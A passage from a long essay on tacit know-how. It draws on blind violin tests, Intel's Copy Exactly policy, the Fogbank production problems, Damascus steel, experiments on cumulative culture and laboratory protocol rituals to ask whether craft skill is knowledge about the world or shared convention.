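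Laurie Niles, a violinist and editor, objected to the soloists' test in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014). The soloists guessed the violins' ages at the end of a long session, with only 30 seconds for each instrument, and she says that players need years to learn what an old violin can do. The short time is a fair objection to the conclusion that soloists could never tell old violins from new ones, but it doesn't support the claim that they can tell immediately. Unfamiliarity also can't explain why the Paris listeners did so badly, because the seven soloists were playing their own violins, four new and three old.

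The choice of instruments is a more serious limitation. In Indianapolis, the researchers picked new violins that played impressively but had to take whichever old ones the owners would lend. In Paris and New York, the new violins also came from a larger pool than the old ones. The tests therefore show that very good new violins can match or beat some famous old ones, not that the average new violin can.

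Su, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri*, question live tests in general because listeners may forget how one violin sounded before they hear the next, and because nobody makes the violins equally loud. They point out that Stradivari violins have done better in blind tests with recordings, where listeners can switch freely between violins. Loudness may well have influenced which violins people preferred in the hall. But musicians claimed that the old violins carried best, so matching the loudness would remove an advantage the violins were supposed to have.

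A newer test gives some support to Stradivari's reputation. Rozzi, Voltini and Antonacci (2022), in *A listening experiment comparing the timbre of two Stradivari with other violins*, recruited 70 violin makers and students in Cremona, Stradivari's home town. A violinist behind a screen played part of a scale on one Stradivari and then on another violin, and the listeners rated how pleasant the second sounded compared with the first. Of the 55 listeners whose ratings were consistent, 43 gave their highest rating to a second Stradivari. But the listeners rated a violin from 1917 about equal to the Stradivari used for comparison, although the 1917 violin was worth about €100,000 and the Stradivari several million. Rozzi and colleagues suspect that a few outstanding instruments have raised the reputation of everything Stradivari made. The violinist could see which instrument he was playing,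 which may have affected his performance, and part of one scale on five violins is limited evidence.

### What separates skill from shared confidence

Violinists do know a lot about violins. In New York, the soloists' preferences agreed with the audience's almost 90% of the time. Wollman, Fritz and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating the Role of Auditory and Tactile Modalities in Violin Quality Evaluation*, found that players judge a violin by the vibrations they feel as well as by its sound, and that they differ in how much they rely on each. Few players could fully describe this trained sensitivity. The tests count against most players' belief that they could hear whether a violin was old.

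Violinists who held that belief could describe the old Italian sound, including how it seems to expand in a large hall, in more detail than most chick sexers could describe a bead. The belief was also widely shared, whereas the professional sexers agreed only moderately about the difficult pictures. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the sexers into two groups, the groups' scores on individual pictures had a correlation of 0.57. So we can't tell which experts have a skill from how well they describe it or how much they agree.

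The experts differ in how their mistakes come to light. A chick's sex doesn't depend on what the sexer thinks, and a sexer who gets it wrong finds out and may lose 35 cents. Learners running the sugar factory likewise see their true output after every round. But a violinist trying a Stradivari usually knows its name and price when she judges its sound. Fritz and colleagues mention an experiment in which people found a wine more pleasant when they were told a higher price. If violins work the same way, every enjoyable hour with a Stradivari would seem to confirm its superiority, much as each new case of typhoid seemed to confirm the physician's hunches.

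A violin's age does not depend on what musicians think, and the players and listeners were no better than chance at judging it. Its pleasantness is less clearly independent of opinion, because the only standard is what people like to hear. Rozzi and colleagues found some similarities between their listeners' ratings and the violins' measured acoustics, so the ratings probably reflect something physical in the sound. But people with different tastes might hear the same features and rank the violins differently. A soloist who can predict what an audience will like may therefore know something about both violins and audiences.

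Founders could test their own lore in a similar way. Suppose a founder is sure that bronze from one supplier pours better. Someone else could melt unmarked bars from several suppliers, ask her to identify each one as she pours it, and then cut open the castings. She might recognise her favourite bronze every time, but its castings might be no sounder than the others. Or she might not recognise it even though its castings are better, in which case she would be right about the bronze but wrong to think that she can tell by pouring it.

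## What factories show when know-how is copied, lost and recovered

A foundry worker who believes that one supplier's bronze pours better can test this by melting bars from other suppliers and cutting open the castings. A chip plant has hundreds of steps that affect one another, so testing beliefs one at a time would take far too long. The American chip maker Intel found it quicker to copy a working plant in detail than to find out which details mattered.

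### Copying a chip plant exactly

A chip maker builds circuits by adding thin layers of material to a silicon disc, called a wafer, and etching patterns into them. The company usually develops a new process at one plant, then transfers it to others for mass production. Engineers judge the transfer largely by yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

Intel once let each plant improve a process when it was transferred there, so engineers bought newer machines, changed settings and kept local habits. When Intel introduced chips with details about one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, two plants made many such changes and then needed several months of special effort to catch up. With the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new plant by three months, and yields took about a year to match. Gasser (1998) reviewed the one-micron chips for Intel in *Achieving high microprocessor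 manufacturing output* and concluded that uncontrolled engineering innovation can limit output during a transfer.

Intel's remedy was a policy called Copy Exactly. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript of a talk at Stanford University, the executive who imposed it recalls that the 21 people at the meeting asked whether they could vote, and he told them they could, but that he had 22 votes. He says every Intel factory has the same paint, tiles, air conditioning, equipment and recipe, and compares the result to McDonald's French fries. AP's *When Intel says 'Copy Exactly,' it means it* (2006) dates the strategy to the mid-1980s, though Intel's engineers worked out the full system in the early 1990s.

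The rule was to copy everything that might affect the process, or how people ran it, unless copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. This included the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers could not use a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even if the pressure was the same. Two pumps that give the same pressure in steady running may behave differently when the machine starts up, the weather changes or the parts get old.

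Engineers then compared the plants at four stages: what went into each machine, the layers that came out, small test structures on the wafer, and the finished chips. If a layer came out too thick, they had to find out how the plants differed instead of shortening the step. Shortening it might restore the thickness but upset something else that nobody was measuring.

Copying also makes faults easier to find, because there are fewer changes to check. If a plant makes 40 changes and its yield falls, any one of them could be the cause, or any of the 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2) could be interacting. If it makes only two changes, there are two changes and one pair to check. When a copied Intel plant had trouble with the fine metal lines on its chips, engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe.

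By adopting the policy, Intel's managers in effect admitted that their engineers could run a working process without being able to list everything it depended on. Air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had once seemed negligible, but they affected results as chips got smaller. Even the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had turned out to have a catastrophic effect.

The success of an exact copy doesn't show which details matter, because a plant with the same paint will work whether or not the paint matters. Intel's engineers warned against spending money on matching things that had no effect, which assumes that they could sometimes identify those things. They also had to accept a different mains voltage in Europe, and could still make the process work there.

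Some of the benefit of identical plants comes from convention. Intel can move a product from one plant to another because both use the same recipe, and a different shared recipe might have worked just as well. But convention doesn't explain the low yields of plants that changed the recipe on their own. Their yields would have been just as low if they had all agreed to make the same changes.

Intel reported that two new plants using the method matched the original plant's yield from the start. This is good evidence that the whole package worked, but it doesn't show how much the pipes and hoses contributed. The comparison was between different generations of chips, and Intel had also introduced joint committees, shared documents and regular inspections of both production lines by engineers from both plants.

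The policy also covered people's working habits. Meyer, a blogger who thinks it turned factory workers into zombies, quotes an Intel plant manager who said that it included "what the human being does and how they interact with the machine". According to STVP, many employees hated being forbidden to "twist knobs" at their own plant. They could still suggest improvements, but all the plants had to adopt any change together.

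When a company copies a plant, it often sends people as well as documents. *Copy Exactly!*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions A123 Systems, a battery maker that reproduced its South Korean operations in the United States with the help of Korean engineers who knew the process. Engineers can also take know-how to a competitor. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, China, had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine for printing circuits on wafers. The team included former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines. At the time, the prototype produced the extreme ultraviolet light it needed but had not made any working chips.

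The engineers presumably saved the project years of trial and error. But the team also had parts from older machines to study, so we can't tell how much of its progress came from what the engineers remembered. And their experience wasn't enough to produce a chip.

### Whether the know-how was in the workers or the plant

Car factories make it easier to separate what workers know from what the plant contributes, because different people use the same production line. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed records of hundreds of processes along the line at an assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks of production. When a second shift started later, its defect rate was close to the first shift's at that time.

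If the improvement had been in the first shift's manual skills, the second shift should have started with many more defects. Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were important in bringing the knowledge to the plant's attention but did not retain most of it. Suppose a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping and tells an engineer, who adds a clip to hold it. The next shift will fit the seal correctly without knowing that it used to slip.

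The second shift might also have learned from the first by watching or being told. In that case the workers would have had the know-how, but it would have been easy to pass on. The company could have tested this by moving the experienced shift to a plant without the clips and other improvements. If the shift's defect rate stayed low there, the workers' own skill would be the likely reason.

The early improvement may not have come from practice. Jovanovic (1995) points out that much of what looks like learning by doing results from costly investment when production starts, such as training workers, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment to run properly. He still thinks the many real examples and experiments strongly suggest that learning by doing matters. In any case, the extra engineers would have had to find out what was wrong before they could fix it.

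Know-how was much harder to separate from workers in the pulp mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators judged the process by touch, smell and sound. One could slap a roll of pulp and estimate its moisture content. Another judged the paper's condition by how static electricity near the machine affected his hair. When the mills introduced computer controls, operators moved to control rooms and had to learn what the numbers on a screen meant about pulp they could no longer touch.

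Zuboff relied mainly on interviews and observation, so her book doesn't establish how accurate the slaps were. A moisture meter could have tested this. But if the operator was as good as people believed, the second shift could not have acquired his skill just by working at the same station.

The moisture in the pulp and the slipping of the seal are both physical facts that workers cannot change by agreement, but they differ in who knows them. The clip holds the seal in place without having any knowledge of how to do so. If the worker and the engineer leave, it will go on preventing defects that nobody in the plant remembers. So some of a factory's know-how, in the loose sense of whatever makes its process succeed, may no longer be anyone's knowledge.

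### What happens when practice stops

People need practice to maintain their skills, and they eventually retire. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that people can lose a technology this way. If some of the necessary know-how passes only from person to person, a long enough break will leave nobody to pass it on. The next generation will then have to reinvent what it can't learn from documents and old equipment.

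MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is about how much the next generation would have to rediscover. They did not claim that it would have to start where the first inventors did. People who know that something can be done have an advantage over those who don't, and they may also have better instruments. The argument also depends on the claim that some know-how passes only through personal contact, a claim that the laser and sapphire cases supported less strongly than Collins first suggested.

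Economists have found signs of forgetting in ordinary production. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that costs did not simply fall as a firm's total output grew. The data fitted a model in which the value of past experience declines over time. One can write such a model as

*E*(now) = *δ* × *E*(before) + *q*

where *E* is the firm's stock of experience, *q* is the number of aircraft it has just built, and *δ* is the fraction of experience it keeps from one month to the next. Suppose *δ* is 0.96 and the firm builds nothing for a year. It will keep 0.96¹², or about 61%, of its experience. If each doubling of experience cuts the cost of an aircraft by 20%, the next one will cost about 17% more than it would have before the break.

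The model treats experience as a single quantity, so it cannot show what the firm forgot. Experienced workers may have left, the remaining workers may have got out of practice, or the firm may have broken up a well-organised production line. *Learning and Forgetting* also found that only some of a firm's experience carried over to the next generation of an aircraft. That would make sense if much of the experience consisted of facts about one design.

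Organisations still worry about this kind of loss. Los Alamos National Laboratory devoted an issue of its magazine in 2026 to mentoring and other ways of passing on tacit knowledge not found in manuals or databases. A news story reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group (2026) reports that the federal office for environmental clean-up at Los Alamos lost about 40% of its staff in two years, mostly through a resignation programme. Officials reported that the national clean-up effort was losing knowledge. But staff losses alone don't show that anyone has become unable to do a job, which would take a case in which people tried to restart a process and failed.

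### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed to make more of it for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes what went wrong.

The agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained. The agency considered an alternative material that was cheaper and easier to make, but abandoned the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier programme, the agency had said that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

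A new plant started about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. The agency made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories in an effort called Code Blue, but still missed its deadline that September and didn't succeed until the spring of 2008.

The trouble involved an impurity. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a Los Alamos article that Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* publicised again, explains that the quality of the original product had depended on this impurity, though its makers had neither realised nor recorded that it mattered. The new material contained too little of it, and once the team understood this, they could control the amount deliberately.

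Officials disagreed about whether to call this a loss of knowledge. GAO wrote that the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency said that it had not lost the recipe, and that its difficulties were normal for anyone building a new plant for a complex material, although the retirements had made them worse (statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009).

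Both descriptions could be partly right. The agency may have kept the recipe, meaning the instructions the original makers would have given. But if those makers didn't know that the impurity mattered, the agency could not have lost that knowledge when they retired. Even a complete record of what they knew would not have included it, and calling one of them might not have helped.

This makes Fogbank a weaker example of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument than it first appears. Experienced staff might have noticed the problem sooner or remembered a similar fault, and the new team did run into failures like those the original scientists had noted. But it seems that nobody had known the decisive fact before, so the team learned something new about the material as well as recovering an old ability.

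### The argument from failure and recovery

Cases like these support an argument against the view that know-how is only a convention among practitioners:

1. If know-how were only agreement, a new group could make its own agreement and succeed.
2. Some new groups agree on what to do and still fail, until their procedure matches something in the materials.
3. Therefore know-how is not only agreement, and whether it succeeds depends partly on the world.

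A playground game illustrates the first premise because its rules are a convention. Children who have forgotten them can invent new ones and start playing. The Fogbank team could not solve its problem that way. It had a procedure, a plant and an official order to make the work a priority, but the batches were still bad, and adopting a different view of the impurity would not have made them good.

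However, people can also fail because they don't match a convention. If a spy service loses the key to a cipher, its new recruits can't read the old messages until they recover the key. Their failure doesn't show that the cipher reflects a fact of nature, because the key was an arbitrary choice and the recruits can invent another cipher for new messages. To apply the argument to a factory, we therefore have to ask whether the new group needed to match the old group's choices or only to make something that worked.

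With Fogbank it was some of both. The Navy strongly preferred the original material because of its test record, and by 2007 the agency was paying to develop the alternative again. If the Navy had accepted the alternative from the start, the fault in the new Fogbank would have mattered much less. People decided what the material had to do, but they could not decide whether a batch met those requirements.

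The most obvious rival explanation is that the agency had lost its equipment. This is a good objection to the claim that the know-how simply left with the staff, and it also applies to the imported lamp machine. But it doesn't support the view that know-how is convention, because equipment matters for what it does to the material. If the new plant failed because it differed from the old one, the failure still had a physical cause.

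The same is true of lost records. Fuller records might have saved the agency a year, but only if they described something that affected the product. The missing records therefore count against the claim that the know-how could not be written down, but they don't settle whether it was knowledge about the world.

Bad management explains a good deal of the delay. GAO found that the plant opened a year late and that the whole programme slipped by almost exactly the same amount. It also criticised the agency for underusing the pilot plant, where staff had already learned that certain techniques greatly affected quality. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the report showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise.

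The $69 million overrun is also a poor measure of what the agency had forgotten, because only $22 million of it went on solving the production problems. The agency spent another $23 million on the alternative material and $24 million on keeping a separate assembly plant on standby.

But poor management does not explain the fault, only why the agency had so little time to deal with it. If the team had started earlier, it would probably have found the problem before the deadline instead of after it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico goes further and says the agency only needed to give some emphasis to restarting production. Code Blue counts against this, because it gave Fogbank plenty of emphasis but did not produce usable material in time, and the extra effort helped only once it led people to the impurity.

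We also can't infer from Fogbank how often new groups fail, because auditors are unlikely to report on an agency that restarts an old process without difficulty. The second shift at the car plant did well almost immediately, and so did Intel's copied plants. These successes are compatible with the argument, which only requires that some groups fail despite agreeing. The second shift used a line that other people had already corrected, and Intel's engineers copied nearly everything, including the conditions that mattered.

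A team might copy an Intel plant perfectly without knowing why any of its steps are there. The team's success would depend on facts about silicon, but so does the success of the machines. The argument therefore supports the claim that know-how is about the world, but we need a further reason to say that the people who have it know something.

### Chang's account of active knowledge

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang offers such a reason in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). He thinks philosophers have focused too much on knowledge as the possession of true statements, and proposes that we think of knowledge first as an ability to do things, which he calls active knowledge. Knowing facts still matters, but people use facts in activities such as measuring, predicting and making, and they rely on other activities to check whether a statement is true.

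Chang judges an activity by its operational coherence, which means roughly that the things people do in it fit together to achieve its aim. This differs from logical consistency. The instructions for making Fogbank could be consistent, and the workers could follow them without a mistake, but the activity would not be coherent in Chang's sense if batches kept coming out wrong. It became coherent when the team adjusted the process to suit the material.

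Coherence therefore depends on more than the people involved. Chang describes real things as "mind-framed but not mind-controlled". People decide what to count as an impurity, which properties to measure and what a batch is for, but they don't decide what happens when the impurity is missing. This fits the Navy's part in the Fogbank story quite well, as well as Polanyi's view that a technique makes sense only in relation to a human purpose.

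On Chang's account, the pulp-mill operator who slaps the roll can have knowledge even if he has no theory of moisture and can't describe what his palm feels. He is trying to find out whether the pulp is dry enough, and slapping the roll helps him do that. A clip or a sieve has no aims and isn't carrying out an activity, so Chang can deny that it knows anything. An intellectualist could reply that the operator's activity is coherent because he knows the fact that slapping the roll is a way to judge the pulp. Chang's account doesn't rule that out, though it treats the ability as more basic.

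Operational coherence is less useful for distinguishing facts about materials from conventions. Driving on the left in Britain and playing chess are both coherent activities, although people could change the rules of either. An activity can be coherent because it fits how other people behave or because it fits how bronze or silicon behaves. To find out which, we still have to ask what would happen if everyone involved agreed to do something else.

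The original Fogbank makers succeeded for years, so Chang should say that they had active knowledge. But their success depended on an impurity whose importance they hadn't noticed, and a slightly cleaner process would have ended it. Someone who thinks that knowledge excludes luck may hesitate to say that they knew how to make Fogbank. Chang could answer that coherence comes in degrees, and that the later team had more of the ability, and more knowledge, because it could cope with a change that would have defeated the original makers.

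Coherence also depends on which aim we have in mind. The physician who spread typhoid by feeling his patients' tongues was trying to predict who would fall ill, and he did so very well. His activity was coherent for that purpose, so it seems that Chang would have to credit him with some knowledge. But it failed badly as a way to care for patients, which he could have discovered by washing his hands.

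## Techniques that work though nobody knows why

The first makers of Fogbank didn't know that it depended on an impurity, and this kind of ignorance is fairly common. A technique is causally opaque when the people who use it don't know which of its steps matter or why they work. Opacity comes in degrees, and a technique that is opaque to a smith may be clear to a metallurgist. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of people making baskets, notes that someone who finds a discarded tool may be able to work out how to make another, but that this is less plausible when the tool's construction is causally opaque.

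Someone who uses a technique may know some of these claims without knowing the others:

- This procedure works.
- This step matters.
- This is why the step matters.

Many varieties of manioc, a tropical root, release cyanide unless people process them thoroughly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this case to argue that people can pass on a method without understanding the reasons for its steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses his work. A cook whose family has eaten manioc safely for years has good evidence that her procedure works, but she would need some chemistry to find out why a step such as soaking matters. Even testing whether it matters would be hard, because she would have to leave it out, and small doses of cyanide may take years to do visible harm.

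People can also know that a step matters without knowing why. The Glasgow physicists learned that some people's skin grease worked better than others', but they didn't need to know what was in it.

### A wheel that got faster

People may improve a technique that nobody understands by keeping the changes that happen to help and copying them from each other. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this idea in an experiment in Lille, France, which they reported in 2019.

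Students in 14 chains of five tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings. Each student had five tries, and all but the first in each chain started by seeing the previous student's last two settings and their speeds.

The wheel spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, but moving the top weight and the downhill weight outwards gives it a better start, so the best setting for speed is a compromise. After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

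| Average result | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Time to cover one metre | About 29 seconds | About 25 seconds |
| Correct predictions out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement, but their predictions got no better.

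In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. This had no clear effect on speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both principles. Another 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 received one about the position of the centre of mass, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one principle tried a narrower range of wheels. They understood that principle better than students without a theory did, but understood the other worse.

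The students had some understanding from the start. They scored better than the 3.3 expected from guessing, and they tended to shift the weight upwards and downhill, which is sensible. The experiment therefore suggests that a technique can improve without anyone's understanding improving, but not that it can improve without any understanding at all.

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon doubted even the weaker claim and repeated the experiment. Their paper *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that the Lille test had a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer was right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. The Lyon group wrote new tests of 24 questions without this option, and also gave them to people who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased along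 the chains as the wheels got faster.

The flaw in the Lille test would have lowered scores all along the chain, so it doesn't by itself explain why they stayed level. But it could have hidden part of an improvement. If students wasted a third of their answers, three extra correct answers would have shown up as only two.

The Lyon result doesn't show that better understanding made the wheels faster, though. Later students inherited better wheels and may have learned from them. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They noticed that in all three versions a new student's first wheel was often a little slower than the previous student's last one. The students apparently explored for themselves before using what they had inherited. Högberg and colleagues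 concluded that the experiment measures what people do and can't show how they think.

Part of the dispute is about how much one person could work out by reasoning. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* (2020), Derex and his co-authors replied that Osiurak's broader theory neglects the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without help from others. That seems right, but people could still reason about what they inherit. The individual students matter more than the trend for the question of know-how, because a student at the end of a Lille chain could typically produce a fast wheel and still get half the predictions wrong.

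### What Hadza bow makers can explain

A wheel in a laboratory is a poor substitute for a tool people depend on for their living. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports a study by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood, who interviewed skilled Hadza bow makers and compared the makers' beliefs about trade-offs in bow design with the results of experiments and engineering research.

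Making the limbs thicker involves such a trade-off. Doubling the thickness of a flat strip of wood makes it about eight times as stiff, so the bow stores more energy when the archer bends it by the same amount. But the archer may not be strong enough to bend it that far, and the wood at the surface stretches twice as much, which makes it more likely to break.

*Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, says the results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without "complete causal understanding". But the study does not show that the makers understood nothing. Harris and his colleagues planned to investigate which aspects of the bow are associated with causal knowledge.

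Interviews may also underestimate what a maker knows. Someone who answers a question about thickness wrongly may still shave a bow limb correctly when he feels it bend, just as a cyclist can ride with a false theory of how riding works. To find out whether a maker lacks the knowledge or just can't state it, the researchers could hand him two unfinished bows and ask which would shoot faster, much as the students judged pairs of wheels.

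### Damascus steel

Blades of Damascus steel have pale swirling patterns on a nearly black background. Smiths forged them from small cakes of Indian steel, known as wootz, which weighed about 2.3 kilograms and contained about 1.5% carbon. The best patterned blades date from the 16th and 17th centuries, and smiths probably stopped making the highest-quality patterns around 1750. For the next two hundred years, metallurgists argued about how the smiths had made them.

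The pattern comes from particles of iron carbide, a hard compound of iron and carbon, which lie in bands a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 1998) describes experiments that repeatedly produced such bands, provided the steel contained traces of certain other elements. Vanadium worked particularly well. As little as 40 parts per million was effective, which is less than a tenth of a gram in a whole cake.

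They then analysed seven old blades. Six contained at least 40 parts per million of vanadium. The seventh contained almost none, but it had more than enough manganese to produce the same effect.

They discovered this partly by luck. One of their raw materials was an industrial iron made from Canadian ore that contained vanadium, so for a time they too relied on an ingredient whose importance they hadn't recognised. Even after they knew that vanadium mattered, they did not fully know why. They thought that it collected between the growing crystals as the cake solidified and that carbide particles later clustered there during forging, but in 1998 they considered the details of the clustering unresolved. *Damascus Steel Revisited* (Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues, 2018) reports further support for this explanation from a comparison of blades made from slowly and quickly cooled ingots.

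A smith needed the right technique as well as the right steel. The old wootz blades contain a lot of phosphorus, which makes steel brittle when it is hot, and smiths in 19th-century Paris could not forge wootz without cracking it. Verhoeven and colleagues solved this problem by packing the ingot in flakes of iron oxide and heating it for 10 to 12 hours at 1,100–1,200 °C, which gave it a rim of nearly pure iron that held the brittle interior together. An old, partly forged bar from an Indian armoury had received the same treatment. The rim also hides the pattern, so the smith had to grind it off before he could see whether the pattern had formed.

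Smiths could teach apprentices how to heat and grind the steel, but not how to choose steel with the right trace elements, because ingots with and without them look the same. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the original ore eventually ran out or became inaccessible. The smiths' method then stopped working, so they stopped teaching it, and nobody was left to use it if suitable ore turned up later.

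The evidence that trace elements matter is strong, because it comes from both new experiments and old blades. The idea that a change in ore ended the craft is a conjecture, which Verhoeven and colleagues say could be tested against the composition of Indian ores. Secrecy or a fall in demand for expensive swords could also have ended it. India was not the only source of such steel. *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000) describes Central Asia as a major producer, and says that the Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov replicated Damascus steel in the 19th century. Verhoeven and colleagues reply to earlier claims such as Anosov's that modern bladesmiths have not been able to reproduce the blades by those methods. The argument goes back to at least 1987, when Verhoeven challenged the metallurgists Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, as Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven* recounts.

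If the conjecture is true, a smith in 1650 could have made patterned blades all his life, while a descendant in 1780 followed exactly the same method with new ingots and got plain blades. The earlier smith had no skill that his descendant lacked, but it would be odd to say he never knew how to make a patterned blade, since he made hundreds on purpose.

One answer is that both smiths knew how to make a patterned blade from a suitable ingot but couldn't tell which ingots were suitable. The earlier smith didn't need to, because his usual merchant supplied suitable ones. All know-how relies on some favourable conditions, and a baker still knows how to make bread when the shop runs out of yeast. But the baker knows what is missing, whereas the later smith could not have told a merchant what to look for.

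On Stanley and Williamson's analysis, the earlier smith knew that his method was a way for him to make a patterned blade. This was true in 1650 but no longer true in 1780. He was lucky to have the right ore, but if the supply stayed the same for generations, his success was not a fluke, and Carter and Pritchard would in any case say that know-how is compatible with environmental luck. It seems best to say that he knew how to make the blades, but his knowledge covered a narrower range of conditions than he realised.

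He might also have known more about ingots than this story implies. Verhoeven and colleagues think that only a small fraction of Indian crucible steel became well-patterned blades, and some scholars think the good ingots came only from southern India, around Hyderabad. If smiths had noticed this and insisted on steel from that district, they would have known which ingots to use without knowing about vanadium.

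### Rituals in the laboratory

Smiths could not analyse their steel, but people who are well placed to investigate their techniques also keep using ones they can't explain. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome. Biologists use plasmids to copy genes, and they extract and purify the plasmids with a routine procedure called the plasmid prep. In *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1992) studied how laboratories carried out the prep as manuals and commercial kits were beginning to standardise it.

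*The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, a newsletter article about their study, describes a laboratory whose head ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly. The results were acceptable. Then the group discovered that one technician had been unknowingly leaving out two steps. His results were "superb", and he was finishing a three-hour procedure in two hours. The others adopted his version, and the laboratory was still teaching it after he left.

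The scientists Jordan and Lynch interviewed said that the standard steps should work every time, but also that every laboratory had its own superstitions and rituals. One laboratory turned off the overhead lights whenever anyone worked with DNA. Others would use only certain flasks, or sterilised equipment that was already sterile. A habit that people call a ritual isn't necessarily useless, however. Light can damage DNA that contains certain dyes, so turning off the lights might once have had a purpose.

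A new researcher named Edward asked his nine colleagues to show him how they did the prep, and found nine different methods. Each colleague insisted that their own worked, but nobody could give him a good reason for the differences. Edward said he lost friends by demanding one. His own preps failed for a while and then began to succeed, although he thought he was doing nothing differently. He called this "magic", but he may well have changed his technique without noticing.

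Written protocols can omit details that matter and include ones that don't. *Give Us a Protocol and We Will Rise a Lab* (Crabu, 2014) follows three junior biologists in northern Italy as they wrote instructions for growing cells. Their rough notes told them to detach the cells by tapping the bottom of the flask and drawing the liquid in and out of a pipette at least ten times. The final version omitted these details. When one of the biologists asked an experienced technician how long to leave the cells in the incubator, the technician said she never timed it, because she would look at them under a microscope afterwards.

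In *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, Lynch (2002) describes criminal cases in which defence lawyers questioned forensic technicians about the gap between their protocols and what they did. A lawyer can show that a technician skipped a step, but this casts doubt on the result only if the step mattered.

### Leaving out one step at a time

The obvious way to test whether a step matters is to leave it out and keep everything else the same. If the results get worse, the step matters; if not, it may be unnecessary. The technician ran a test like this by accident, but he left out two steps together, which can be misleading. If one step adds a salt and the next washes it out, leaving out both does no harm, but leaving out only the wash may spoil the DNA.

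Steps can also substitute for each other. In a hypothetical foundry, workers dry each sand mould overnight, warm it just before pouring, and tap it twice. Damp sand gives off steam, which leaves holes in the casting, but either drying or warming removes enough moisture to prevent this. The workers make 100 castings with each combination of steps.

| Steps left out | Sound castings out of 100 |
|---|---|
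| None | 95 |
| Drying | 95 |
| Warming | 94 |
| Tapping | 95 |
| Drying and warming | 40 |
| Drying and tapping | 94 |
| Warming and tapping | 95 |
| Drying, warming and tapping | 41 |

If the workers leave out only one step at a time, all three steps seem to have no effect. If they then drop all three, more than half of their castings fail. They need the other rows of the table to see that either drying or warming is enough and that tapping does nothing.

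Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three steps have only eight combinations, but ten have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which would take 102,400 castings at 100 per combination. Removing steps cumulatively takes far fewer. The workers leave out drying, see no difference, and stop doing it. They then leave out warming as well, get much worse results, and put it back. Finally they leave out tapping and find that they don't need it. After the first batch, three tests are enough to reduce the recipe to warming alone.

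If they had tested warming first, they would have ended up with only drying. Two foundries could therefore arrive at different recipes, and each would be right that it can't drop its one remaining step. Something similar might explain part of the variety Edward found. One round of removal isn't always enough, though. Someone who tests the wash before the salt will keep the wash and then drop the salt. They will have to test the wash again to discover that there is nothing left to wash out.

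A step may matter only with certain materials. When Verhoeven and colleagues stopped adding phosphorus to their steel, it was no longer brittle when hot, so they no longer needed the long heating that had prevented cracks. Other steps work by repetition. The bands in Damascus steel start to appear after a few rounds of heating and become clear after six to eight, so a smith who left out one of eight heats might see no difference and conclude that none of them mattered.

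Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose skipping a step raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%. A worker who skips it for 30 batches has about a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of seeing no failures. She could reasonably think the step was useless, even though it prevents two-thirds of the failures that would occur without it.

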